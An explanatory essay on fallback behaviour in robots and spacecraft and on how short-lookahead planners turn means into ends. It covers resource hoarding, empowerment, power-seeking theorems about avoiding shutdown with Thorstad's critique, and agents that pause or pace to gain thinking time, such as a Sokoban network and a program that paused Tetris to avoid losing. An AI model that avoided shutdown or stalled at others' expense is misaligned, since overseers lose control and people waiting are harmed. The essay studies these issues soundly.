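*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 because several cars could not get through flooded streets and were holding up traffic. Earlier in the year, its cars in San Antonio had made the opposite mistake and driven into deep water. A fallback helps only if the software detects that it needs one. Also in November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they had trouble with closed motorway lanes and with junctions where an officer directs traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is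 Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes one that tried to drive past a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. The software presumably had a plan that passed its own checks, so nothing triggered a stop.

### Why a fleet is different

If each of 800 cars needed help for one minute in every 1,000, independently of the others, on average fewer than one would be waiting at any moment. But a power cut or a lost network puts all of them in the same situation at once, and since they run the same software, they respond the same way.

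The stopped cars can then block one another, as some robotaxis did in the December power cut, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Someone may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car separately. The warehouse algorithm described earlier avoids this problem by keeping a joint recovery plan for all its robots. Joint planning is harder in a city, because most of the traffic does not belong to the fleet.

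### Drones that lose their link

A multi-rotor drone has to keep its motors running to stay in the air. If it loses the radio link to its pilot, it can hover, return to its starting point or land. It does this because commands from outside have stopped arriving, and its own computer may still be working perfectly.

| Fallback | When it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The link comes back within a minute or two | The battery runs down far from home |
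| Return | The drone knows its position and the way back is clear | There is a building or restricted airspace on the way |
| Land | The drone has lost its position or has little charge left | There is water, a road or a crowd below |

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost data link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to others. It doesn't prescribe a particular response. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, normally makes a copter return home if it loses radio control, or land if it doesn't know its position.

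A drone can also use these fallbacks in sequence, but it has to start for home while it still has enough charge to get there. Suppose it is 2 kilometres away, flies at 10 metres per second and has enough charge for 8 minutes. The return takes 200 seconds, so it can hover for 280 seconds before leaving. With a headwind of 5 metres per second, the return takes 400 seconds and the drone can hover for only 80. Many consumer drones continually estimate the charge they need to get home and turn back when the battery approaches that level, which protects the people below as well as the drone.

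The return can fail too. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have flown back to base, but a software fault caused it to continue for about 23 miles and enter restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

### Walking robots that fall without power

Factory machines usually have an emergency stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

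A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, is the simplest kind and works for a conveyor belt. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so without power it falls. If its mass is 1 metre above its feet and it is leaning by 2 degrees, it will hit the floor after about one and a half seconds and could hurt anyone nearby. Keeping the power on is also risky if the robot has stopped because its balance controller is faulty.

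Users of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can cut its power at once or let it sit down first. Sitting down is much gentler but requires working motors and software, so the immediate cut remains necessary as a last resort. Programs that supply the emergency stop have to check in regularly, and the robot stops if they don't. Committees at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

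### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft's standard fallback is called *safe mode*. When a monitor detects a serious fault, such as low voltage, a wrong orientation or a computer reset, the spacecraft stops its planned activities. A solar-powered spacecraft typically switches off its instruments and other equipment it doesn't need for survival, turns its panels to the Sun, and listens for instructions from Earth. Many spacecraft also have a timer that starts a fallback if no command has arrived for a set time, often several days.

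Engineers design safe mode to secure energy and keep the spacecraft operating. Without power, the spacecraft can't keep its electronics warm or receive the commands that would repair it. Safe mode usually means losing some observations, and ground controllers can end it when they have solved the problem. Saving power here serves the mission, so it isn't an instrumental drive.

An overloaded computer can also trigger safe mode. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, NASA's New Horizons overloaded its main computer by compressing scientific data while storing the commands for the flyby. An onboard monitor switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode, and controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes. New Horizons has a nuclear power source, so it did not need to find the Sun. It resumed its scientific work on 7 July.

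Waiting for orders during the flyby itself would have been disastrous, because a radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth and the spacecraft could not turn back for a second attempt. Engineers therefore programmed New Horizons to respond to a fault around closest approach by recovering and rejoining its planned sequence, instead of entering safe mode. They did something similar for the Cassini spacecraft's arrival at Saturn in 2004. Cassini had to fire its engine for 96 minutes to enter orbit, and would have flown past the planet if it had stopped and waited. Engineers set up its software to continue the manoeuvre after a fault, with a second engine in reserve. In both cases, they temporarily gave the mission priority over the usual protection of the spacecraft.

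Even a fallback as simple as finding the Sun relies on sensors. In June 1998, the solar observatory SOHO repeatedly entered its emergency mode for finding the Sun. One gyroscope was switched off, but the emergency mode still used its signal, so the thrusters fired to correct a rotation that did not exist. Controllers then switched off a second gyroscope, which was working correctly, because its readings disagreed with those of the first. The spacecraft began to spin, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and it lost power. Controllers did not receive another signal from it for more than five weeks.

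A spacecraft in safe mode can usually wait for days because it isn't in anyone's way. A robotaxi that stops and waits for instructions is doing much the same thing, but it may block an ambulance, and hundreds of other robotaxis may be waiting for the same few people to respond.

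## How short lookahead can turn useful means into ends

A planner can come to favour energy or some other resource without anyone deciding that it should, unlike a spacecraft in safe mode, which saves energy because engineers chose that behaviour. If the planner's lookahead stops before the goal, the goal doesn't help it choose between plans. The plans then differ mostly in their leaf values, which are the estimated values of the states where lookahead stops. Designers and training processes usually base these estimates on whatever has helped in the past.

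### Material in chess

Chess shows why planners need leaf values. Shannon (1950) estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A computer that checked one of these games per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, so a chess program has to stop searching early and estimate the value of the positions it has reached.

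A perfect judgement would need only three values, for positions that are won, drawn or lost. Shannon knew no practical way to calculate it and suggested a rough score instead:

200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The first six are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W is for pawn weaknesses, and M is for legal moves. The king gets 200 points so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

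Material, meaning the pieces a player has left, is only a means of winning. A player who gives up the queen and delivers checkmate on the next move still wins. Shannon wrote that principles such as valuing material have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that there are probably counterexamples to all of them. If the search reaches checkmate, the 200 points for it outweigh the lost queen. If checkmate lies one move beyond the search, the program counts only the lost queen and rejects the winning move.

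A score based on material can also mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, a search that stops there counts a 9-point gain that will disappear on the next move. Shannon proposed following such exchanges to the end and applying the score only in quiet positions.

A fixed stopping point can even make a chess program throw pieces away. Suppose the program searches only its own next move and the reply, and it is about to lose a trapped bishop, worth 3 points, whatever it does. It can first offer a pawn that gives check. The opponent must respond to the check and takes the pawn with the king. This pushes the loss of the bishop beyond the search, so the program counts a loss of only 1 point. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program gives up another pawn in the same way. When it runs out of checks, it loses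 the bishop too, for a total of 5 points instead of 3. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in the 1970s.

### A robot that never leaves its charger

The same thing can happen with a resource that a machine needs. Suppose a delivery robot is at a charger with 40% charge. Its last delivery of the day is three moves away and worth 20 points, and its shift ends when it delivers. Each move uses 1 percentage point of charge, a charging step adds up to 40, and standing still uses none. The planner doesn't discount later rewards. Its leaf value is 0.1 times the remaining charge, or zero once the shift is over. This leaf value is reasonable for most of the working day, when more charge means more deliveries.

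| Planning depth | Value of setting off at once | Value of the best plan that starts with charging | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 (39% left) | 8 (80% charge) | Charges |
| 2 | 3.8 (38% left) | 10 (100% charge) | Charges |
| 3 | 20 (delivery made) | 10 (100% charge) | Delivers |

Once the battery is full, a robot with a planning depth of 1 or 2 still doesn't leave. Staying is worth 10, while being one move away is worth 9.9 and being two moves away is worth 9.8. The robot started with 40% charge and needs only 3% for the delivery, so the extra charge serves no purpose. It has developed an instrumental drive even though its task hasn't changed.

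Giving charge less weight would not help at depths 1 and 2, because the planner has nothing else to compare. The robot would still charge even if each percentage point were worth only a thousandth as much. The weight matters only at depth 3, where the planner can compare the value of charge with that of the delivery. At that depth, the robot delivers if a full battery is worth less than 20, which means a weight below 0.2 per percentage point.

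With a leaf value of zero, every plan of one or two steps is worth zero, so the robot's choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If it breaks them at random and the planning depth is 2, one lucky move brings the delivery within planning range, and the robot completes it. A leaf value of zero is better here than a misleading one, but on a large map the robot could wander for a very long time.

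The harm an interruption does depends on when it happens. If the planner normally reaches depth 3 and runs out of time just once, at the charger, the robot charges for one step and then delivers. If the planner instead stops at depth 1 after the robot has made its first move, standing still is worth 3.9 and moving in either direction is worth 3.8, so the robot stands still. The same leaf value causes both the hoarding and the idleness, but the robot gets stuck for good only if its planner is cut short every time.

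### Giving a limited planner a different reward

If a planner's lookahead is too short to reach its goal, a designer might deliberately give it another one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird in a world of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 point per worm. From the worst position, the bird has to look 8 steps ahead to see that reward, and the leaf value is zero, so a bird with a shorter lookahead often moves at random.

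Sorg and colleagues added a reward for novelty. If the bird last took a certain action in its current situation c steps ago, taking it again earns

1 − 1/c

times a weight. An action from the previous step earns nothing, and one from ten steps ago earns 0.9. For each planning depth, they searched for the mixture of food and novelty rewards that led the bird to eat the most worms.

At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward can affect its behaviour. From depth 8 on, the food reward alone leads to the best behaviour. At the depths in between, the added reward helped a great deal, because the bird searched the corridors systematically instead of wandering. In some cases it ate as many worms as a bird that had only the food reward but looked two steps further ahead, or more.

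In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when both were on the same square.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Food reward only | Less than 0.01 |
| Random movement | 6 |
| Best mixture of food and novelty | 75 |
| Tracks where the worm could be | 115 |

The best mixture gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of food. The bird whose goal exactly matched the designer's did much worse than one that moved at random.

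Novelty is only a means of finding worms, but agents in these experiments did better when it was rewarded as an end in itself. This supports the general idea that a limited agent may need a goal of its own. The experiments don't establish that short lookahead makes agents gather resources, because the added reward was for novelty, not for stored food, energy or survival.

Sorg and colleagues also chose the mixture separately for each depth. But a planner that works under varying deadlines uses the same reward for every decision, even though the depth it reaches changes. A novelty reward that helps at depth 4 might distract the bird when it has time to look 8 steps ahead, though they did not test this.

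### How a shaping reward becomes a leaf value

Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. This is called shaping, and it can go wrong if the agent finds a way to collect the small rewards forever. A method from 1999, *potential-based shaping*, prevents that. The designer gives each state s a potential L(s), and a step from s to s′ earns an extra

γL(s′) − L(s)

An agent that leaves a good state loses the extra reward it received for entering it, apart from a difference due to discounting. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.

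That guarantee doesn't cover a planner that stops early. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), prove that for such a planner, potential-based shaping is equivalent to a leaf value. Over three steps, the extra rewards are

[γL(s₁) − L(s₀)] + γ[γL(s₂) − L(s₁)] + γ²[γL(s₃) − L(s₂)] = γ³L(s₃) − L(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. The planner can't change its starting state, so L(s₀) is the same for every plan, and only γ³L(s₃), a leaf value of L at the last state, can affect the choice.

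With a potential of 0.1 times the charge, the robot at the charger gains 4 points for charging from 40% to 80% and loses 0.1 for a move. Subtracting the starting value of 4 from the table's values for depth 1 gives the same numbers. A designer who relied on the 1999 guarantee would still get a robot that never leaves its charger.

The equivalence works in the other direction too, so a designer can reproduce any leaf value by changing the reward. A reward can also distinguish between routes that end in the same state, which a leaf value can't do because it depends only on the last state. For example, if two routes lead to the same shelf and one goes through a crowded aisle, a reward can penalise going through the aisle.

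Sorg and colleagues point out that if a planner examines every possibility up to its horizon, exact leaf values fully correct for stopping there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and exact leaf values, the robot would leave the charger even at depth 1, because a move would be worth 16.2 and charging about 14.6. Short lookahead therefore turns means into ends only when leaf values are inaccurate, but a designer who could calculate exact ones would hardly need a planner.

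A planner that only samples possible outcomes can choose badly even with exact leaf values. Sorg and colleagues tested this in small mazes with eight pits, where one move in five didn't go as intended and the planner sampled two outcomes of each action. With exact leaf values, it did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, because sampling errors build up in a deeper search. With rewards fitted to the planner's own errors, it performed close to optimally at every depth tested. The fitted rewards could discourage it from crossing risky squares on the way to a leaf, which leaf values can't do.

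### Counting possible futures

Shannon's score includes 0.1 points for each legal move, whatever the move is good for. Under empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, an agent values only such options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea in *Empowerment* with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even if they have no bottle to open right now, because it prepares them for more situations.

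In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is

log₂ N

where N is the number of different states that it could bring about, and later perceive, within a set number of steps. An agent that can move to any of four neighbouring squares has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a world with chance, the definition uses the channel capacity between actions and later sensor readings. This measures how much the agent's choice of actions could at most determine what it senses afterwards. Either way, no goal enters the calculation.

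If the agent's actions make no difference, N is 1 and its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids death without needing a penalty for dying.

Empowerment would change how the robot at the charger behaves. If empowerment counts only the places the robot could reach in three moves, charging from 40% to 100% doesn't increase it. But the robot can do nothing more after its last delivery, so completing that delivery reduces its empowerment to zero. A robot guided by empowerment alone would carry the parcel around and never hand it over. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that such an agent won't seek a goal state with low empowerment.

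Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent into a world of blocks resembling Minecraft. Before each action, the agent scored each state it could reach in one step. To do this, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from that state and counted the different places where they ended. The agent is a planner with a depth of 1 that uses empowerment as its leaf value.

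In one experiment, a stream of lava separated the agent from the larger part of its world. Touching the lava would have permanently immobilised it. The agent picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the lava and crossed to the other side. It received no reward for crossing and would have received no penalty for dying. Every step of building the bridge increased the number of places it could reach, so a lookahead of one step was enough.

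Another agent, which couldn't climb, usually stayed where it was. Its score included all the places it could reach by digging, but digging down would have trapped it. It kept these options open and never used them, much like the robot with the full battery.

The horizon still affected the agent's behavior. When lava spread slowly from the far corner of another world, the agent at first behaved almost as if it weren't there. Once the lava blocked enough of the simulated sequences, the agent built an island, dug tunnels or dammed the flow.

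In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), Jung, Polani and Stone tested empowerment on standard control tasks. One was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly and had to swing it back and forth first. By choosing the actions that led to the most empowered states, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it. It behaved nearly the same as an optimal controller given that goal. The method also kept a simulated bicycle upright from many starting positions and brought a two-link robot into a handstand, for which it could use a ready-made balancing action.

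These tasks suit empowerment well because, as Jung and colleagues say, they are tasks of staying "alive", in which the wrong actions lead to a state with no options. Jung and colleagues also set the number of steps and the amount of simulated noise for each task by trial and error, so these settings depended on some knowledge of the task.

Jung and colleagues compare an agent without a task to a goalkeeper before a penalty kick, who stands in the middle of the goal to be able to reach either side. This would be a good fallback for an agent that doesn't yet know its task, but a bad one for an agent that has a task and has run out of time to think about it.

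*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues for machines that maximise empowerment, and accepts that this includes a drive for self-preservation. It argues that over long periods the same drive could also lead robots to protect others, because cooperation opens up more futures than conflict. Maximising empowerment over the short term generally leads to different actions, and agents may restrict others to gain options quickly. The paper offers no experiments to support this argument. If the argument is right, robots with a shorter horizon would still try to preserve themselves but would have much less reason to care for others.

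### Why many goals favour power

A planner with plenty of time may also gather resources, but it does so because it has worked out that they help with its goal, whereas the robot at the charger gathers energy because it can't work out what its goal requires. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the first kind of agent in 2008, when he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves whatever their goals, because both help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

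Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy would collect from s. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. A state has high power if an agent could do well from it under many different goals.

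Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in permanent shutdown gets the same state's reward forever, which is 0.5 on average, so the power of shutdown is 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in picks the better one, which raises the average to 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 0.9.

The central proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose one door leads to a small room, and another leads to a larger room where the agent can do everything it could do in the small one, and more. If a reward function makes the small room the better choice, swapping the rewards of matching states makes the larger room better. Each reward function that favours the small room is therefore paired with one that favours the larger room, so among all the rearrangements of a set of rewards, at least as many favour the larger room as the small one. This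 holds for every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry the proof requires.

Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result, which covers shutdown, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Suppose an agent can shut down permanently in one move or enter a hall. It can't stay in the hall, but from there it can reach any of nine places and stay. If all rewards are random, shutdown is the best of the ten permanent states in only 10% of cases, so the agent does better by avoiding it in the other 90%.

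The proofs concern optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents following such policies would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also note that designers don't choose rewards at random.

### The case against

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results don't support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter too. An agent that does pursue some power may want far less than control over everyone. Thorstad separates three claims: that power helps with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree.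 The first claim is the easiest to defend, but the danger depends on the third.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem about shutdown could explain why an agent already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to disempower them in the first place. A preference for keeping options open might even give the agent a reason not to. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

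Another objection concerns the counting of states. Thorstad imagines a designer who replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. In the example with the hall, replacing the shutdown state with 91 Dreamland states would make entering Dreamland the best choice in 91% of cases. Either this would work on real agents, and the danger is easy to avoid, or it would fail because a capable agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

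Thorstad adds that an agent maximises its own reward function, so what it would do under a rearranged one is little guide to what it will do. Turner and colleagues partly answer this by offering their result as an expectation for cases where nothing is known about the reward. But something usually is known, and then the number of rearrangements that favour a behaviour is only weak evidence that the agent will show it.

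### The same arguments for a planner that runs out of time

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's farsightedness by its discount factor, γ. An agent with a low γ cares little about later rewards, while a planner that runs out of time may care about them a great deal but lacks the time to work them out. At a planning depth of 1 with no leaf value, the two behave alike, because both choose the neighbouring state with the highest reward. Turner and colleagues note that when rewards follow the same random distribution everywhere, an agent with γ at zero is equally likely to choose either room.

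With one step of lookahead, the agent in the hall example sees only the rewards of shutdown and the hall, so it chooses shutdown half of the time. Having less time to think makes the agent easier to switch off, because it can't see what it would gain by staying on.

A cached value can reverse this. Suppose the agent has learned over many tasks that states like shutdown are followed by an average reward of 0.5, and states like the hall by 0.9. It adds these averages to the rewards it can see. It then chooses shutdown only if shutdown's visible reward exceeds the hall's by more than 0.4, which has a probability of 0.6²/2, or 18%.

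| Agent | Chance that it chooses shutdown |
|---|---|
| Looks all the way ahead | 10% |
| Looks one step ahead, no leaf value | 50% |
| Looks one step ahead, cached leaf value | 18% |

The first and last agents avoid shutdown about equally often, but not in the same cases. The first shuts down whenever that is best for its goal. Suppose the reward is 0.95 for shutdown, 0.6 for the hall and at most 0.5 for each of the nine places beyond it. The first agent shuts down. The last agent values shutdown at 1.45 and the hall at 1.5, so it enters the hall, even though the hall and every place beyond it have lower rewards than shutdown.

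*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the kind of power may also change. Greedier optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term power and farsighted ones long-term power. By analogy, a hurried planner might favour a full battery or a clear space around it over anything that takes many steps to acquire. The theory does not cover hurried planners, however, because it assumes that the agent has finished its calculations.

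Experiments have tested only parts of the mechanism. Keramati and colleagues found that people under time pressure relied more on cached values. The agent in the block world, which looked one step ahead and used a leaf value for options, avoided death and built a bridge. Neither experiment measured whether a planner gathers more of a resource as its time runs out. The arithmetic of the charger example shows that this can happen, but how often it happens in real planners is unknown. A researcher could find out by varying only the time limit of a planner with learned leaf values and counting how often it collects something it can no longer use.

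Thorstad's objections apply to such a planner to different degrees. There is almost no gap between what is useful and what the agent pursues, because the planner maximises its leaf value directly and doesn't check whether charge is still useful. Other values can restrain it only if what is at stake falls within its lookahead. Suppose another robot needs the charger and the designer sets a penalty of 5 points for occupying it. If the penalty applies at once, charging from 40% to 80% is worth 3 points and moving away is worth 3.9, so the robot leaves the charger free. If the penalty applies two steps later, a planner with a depth of 1 charges anyway.

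The objection to counting rearranged reward functions is weaker here, because nobody needs to guess what a typical goal would favour. An engineer can examine the leaf values, or test them if a neural network supplies them. Whether they favour resources depends on the tasks the agent learned from. A robot trained only on short shifts with a full battery might attach no value to charging. Dreamland remains a problem for empowerment, which counts states by definition, but not for a value learned from rewards the agent received.

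Thorstad's point about degree holds almost unchanged. The robot's leaf value stops rising at 100% charge and doesn't favour a second battery or control over the other robots. A leaf value with no upper limit, such as one based on money, would keep rising with further gains, but a planner that sees only a step or two ahead could pursue only the gains it could easily reach in those steps.

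## Agents that stall to gain time to think

Time to think is a resource, like battery charge, because it helps with almost any task. Some of the planners described earlier explicitly calculate whether to act or keep thinking. An agent that makes no such calculation can still learn to stall if stalling brought it more reward during training. The best evidence for this comes from a small neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

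### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with 1.29 million parameters by trial and error, using a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network loses 0.1 points for each step and 1 point for taking a box off a target. It gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. The discount factor is 0.97. Nobody gave the network a search algorithm or a model of the game.

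The game waits for every move, so this agent is never late. However, its network does a fixed amount of computation per move, running its three layers three times. The network is recurrent, meaning its internal activity carries over to the next move, where the computation continues. If the agent needs more computation before a risky push, it can only get it by making other moves first.

### How researchers read the plan

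A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. In Sokoban, the most useful probe uses the activity for one square to predict which direction, if any, the agent will later push a box from that square. Over the whole board, the predictions trace routes from boxes to targets.

A probe could detect activity that has no influence on behaviour, so researchers also change the activity and watch what the agent does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activity to represent the long route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random alterations of similar size worked in at most about a third of cases.

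In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network's plan can be read without probes, because certain parts of its memory each store future moves in one direction. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take its place. These steps take several rounds of computation, which explains why more time could help.

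### Six extra steps

Researchers give the network more time by making the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network keeps running. With six of these thinking steps, the agent solved an extra 4.7% of levels. This gain was slightly smaller with up to 16 steps. The benefit was greatest on levels with long solutions.

On the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, the agent without that time put its first box on a target about four steps too early on average. This earned an easy point but blocked the way for another box. Standing still itself delays the first box, but even without the extra time the agent usually took more than six steps to place it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore think that in many cases the extra time helped the agent find a better plan, rather than only keeping it from making a bad first move.

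Bush and colleagues saw the plan improve in a separately trained network of the same design. They made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. Across 1,000 levels, the plan they read from the network's activity predicted the agent's later actions steadily better as the rounds went on. They also saved a copy of the network after every million steps of early training. The more accurately they could read a copy's plan, the more extra levels it tended to solve when given time to think.

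### Walking in circles

Left to itself, the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on levels of medium difficulty, after merging those that overlapped. Several findings suggest that the agent paces to gain computing time:

- Most cycles start within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles.
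- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually continued as it would have done after the cycle. In at least 60% of cases, its path stayed identical for 30 steps or more.
- After a cycle, the agent almost always got on with the puzzle. In 98.8% of cases, it did not pace again for at least as many steps as the cycle had lasted.
- The plan changes faster during these delays than at other times.
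- A network without memory, which can't carry a computation over to the next move, almost never paced. Training was evidently long enough to remove circles that bring no benefit.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) had already concluded in the first version of the study, *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, that the network learned to pace despite the penalty for every step.

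A rough calculation shows when pacing can be worthwhile. Suppose a level takes 30 steps to solve, the median for the training levels. After discounting, the 10 points for finishing are worth 4.1 at the start. Six steps of pacing reduce this to 3.4 and add about 0.2 points in penalties, so most of the loss comes from delaying the reward. An agent that gets stuck loses about 3.2 points to penalties by the 120-step time limit. Leaving aside the points for single boxes, six steps of pacing are worthwhile if they raise the chance of success from 75% to more than 90%. Two steps need to raise it only to 80%.

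The average gain of 4.7 percentage points from six steps is much too small to make up for that loss, so an agent that paced on every level would lose points. Pacing helps only on levels where a little more thought makes a large difference, and the network seems to have learned during training to recognise some of them.

### Time as a means or an end

Pacing is an instrumental drive only if the agent also paces when more time no longer helps. Most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. The agent largely stopped pacing when it was given the time in another way, and it lost some levels by acting too soon. *Pacing outside the box*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that this haste may be reasonable, since solving fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward when every step carries a penalty.

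The network also seems not to represent that it is pacing. A linear probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored 31% on a combined measure of missed cycles and false alarms, where always answering "yes" scores 12.8%. This is weak evidence, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and an agent can have a habit without representing it.

However, about a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps. When the researchers replaced a cycle with thinking steps, the agent began another soon afterwards in about 18% of cases, compared with about 1% after a real cycle. The agent could be cycling out of habit when the extra time no longer helps, but the network may also have needed more time or switched plans. In one test level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. Counting cycles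 on levels where the plan is already complete and correct would be more informative.

A reader of the summary asked whether the network uses the extra time to search or only to analyse the current position more thoroughly. Later work on the network's memory favours planning. Either way, an agent has an incentive to stall if the extra computation leads to more reward.

### The program that paused Tetris

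*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The paper appeared at a conference for humorous research, but the program is real.

The program first analyses a short recording of a person playing and finds numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the character's position. It treats any increase in these numbers as progress. To choose its moves, it keeps 40 sequences of button presses, each 50 to 800 frames long (up to about 13 seconds). In each round, it tries the first 10 frames of every sequence and estimates how much progress could follow. It commits to the best 10 frames, discards the worst sequences and adds new ones.

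One program played Tetris badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

Murphy doesn't analyse the pause in detail, but the program's design can account for it without assuming that the program understood losing or wanted to keep playing. Its lookahead was so short that it could detect the loss caused by careless stacking only seconds before the end, when the stack was beyond saving. By then, every sequence that continued the game ended in defeat, while pausing lost nothing. The pause button was available because the recording included it. Some of the numbers that the program had learned to increase were simple frame counters, and if these kept running during the pause, waiting would even have counted as progress. Pausing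 came out ahead in every later round too, so the program stayed paused, like the robot that never left its charger.

Pausing did help in another game, Bubble Bobble. With one life left and monsters closing in, the program paused for about 1,000 frames, which gave it time for roughly 100 more rounds of search. It found a good sequence of moves, resumed, and killed three monsters in quick succession. The Tetris program could also search while paused, but there was probably no good sequence left to find.

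Waiting also caused trouble during development. At times, "press no buttons" crowded out all other sequences, because frame counters and the position in the music rise without any input. Murphy had to limit how much weight a sequence could gain. He also considered letting the program skip a turn so that it would not need the pause button to get more search time.

### When timing out pays

Many real-time systems let an agent do something close to pausing. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes a setting in which the agent decides how many frames to spend on a computation, and the fallback is typically to do nothing. If the fallback is harmless and the computation can continue after a timeout, timing out gives the agent more time to think. An agent that has experienced null actions in training can learn to use this, as can a planner that predicts the effects of its own timeouts.

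Designers often want an agent to stall when it needs time to think. Schneider and colleagues want a real-time agent to move at once when waiting would badly hurt its performance, and to keep reasoning when a better decision is worth the delay. But the agent learns when to do each from the penalties in its reward, which may leave out harm to others. Suppose a delivery robot stops in a doorway whenever its planner times out, and its reward counts only deliveries and collisions. If it has no other delivery waiting, it can time out repeatedly without losing reward while people queue behind it.

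The obvious remedy is to charge for every step. Let V(n) be the expected value of acting after n steps of thinking, and let c be the cost of a step. Another step pays if

γV(n+1) − c > V(n)

This is a version of Dean and Boddy's stopping rule, so with diminishing returns the agent eventually acts. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) reaches a corresponding result for discounting alone, where a learned policy stops thinking once the gain from another step no longer makes up for the delay. Suppose the robot in the doorway earns 10 points for a delivery, and successive steps of thinking raise its chance of success from 60% to 75%, 82%, 85% and 86%. Without discounting, it thinks for two steps if the charge is 0.5 points per step and for four if the charge is 0.05. The agent still stalls under the charge, but less, and if c equals the value actually lost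 through delay, the remaining stalls are worthwhile.

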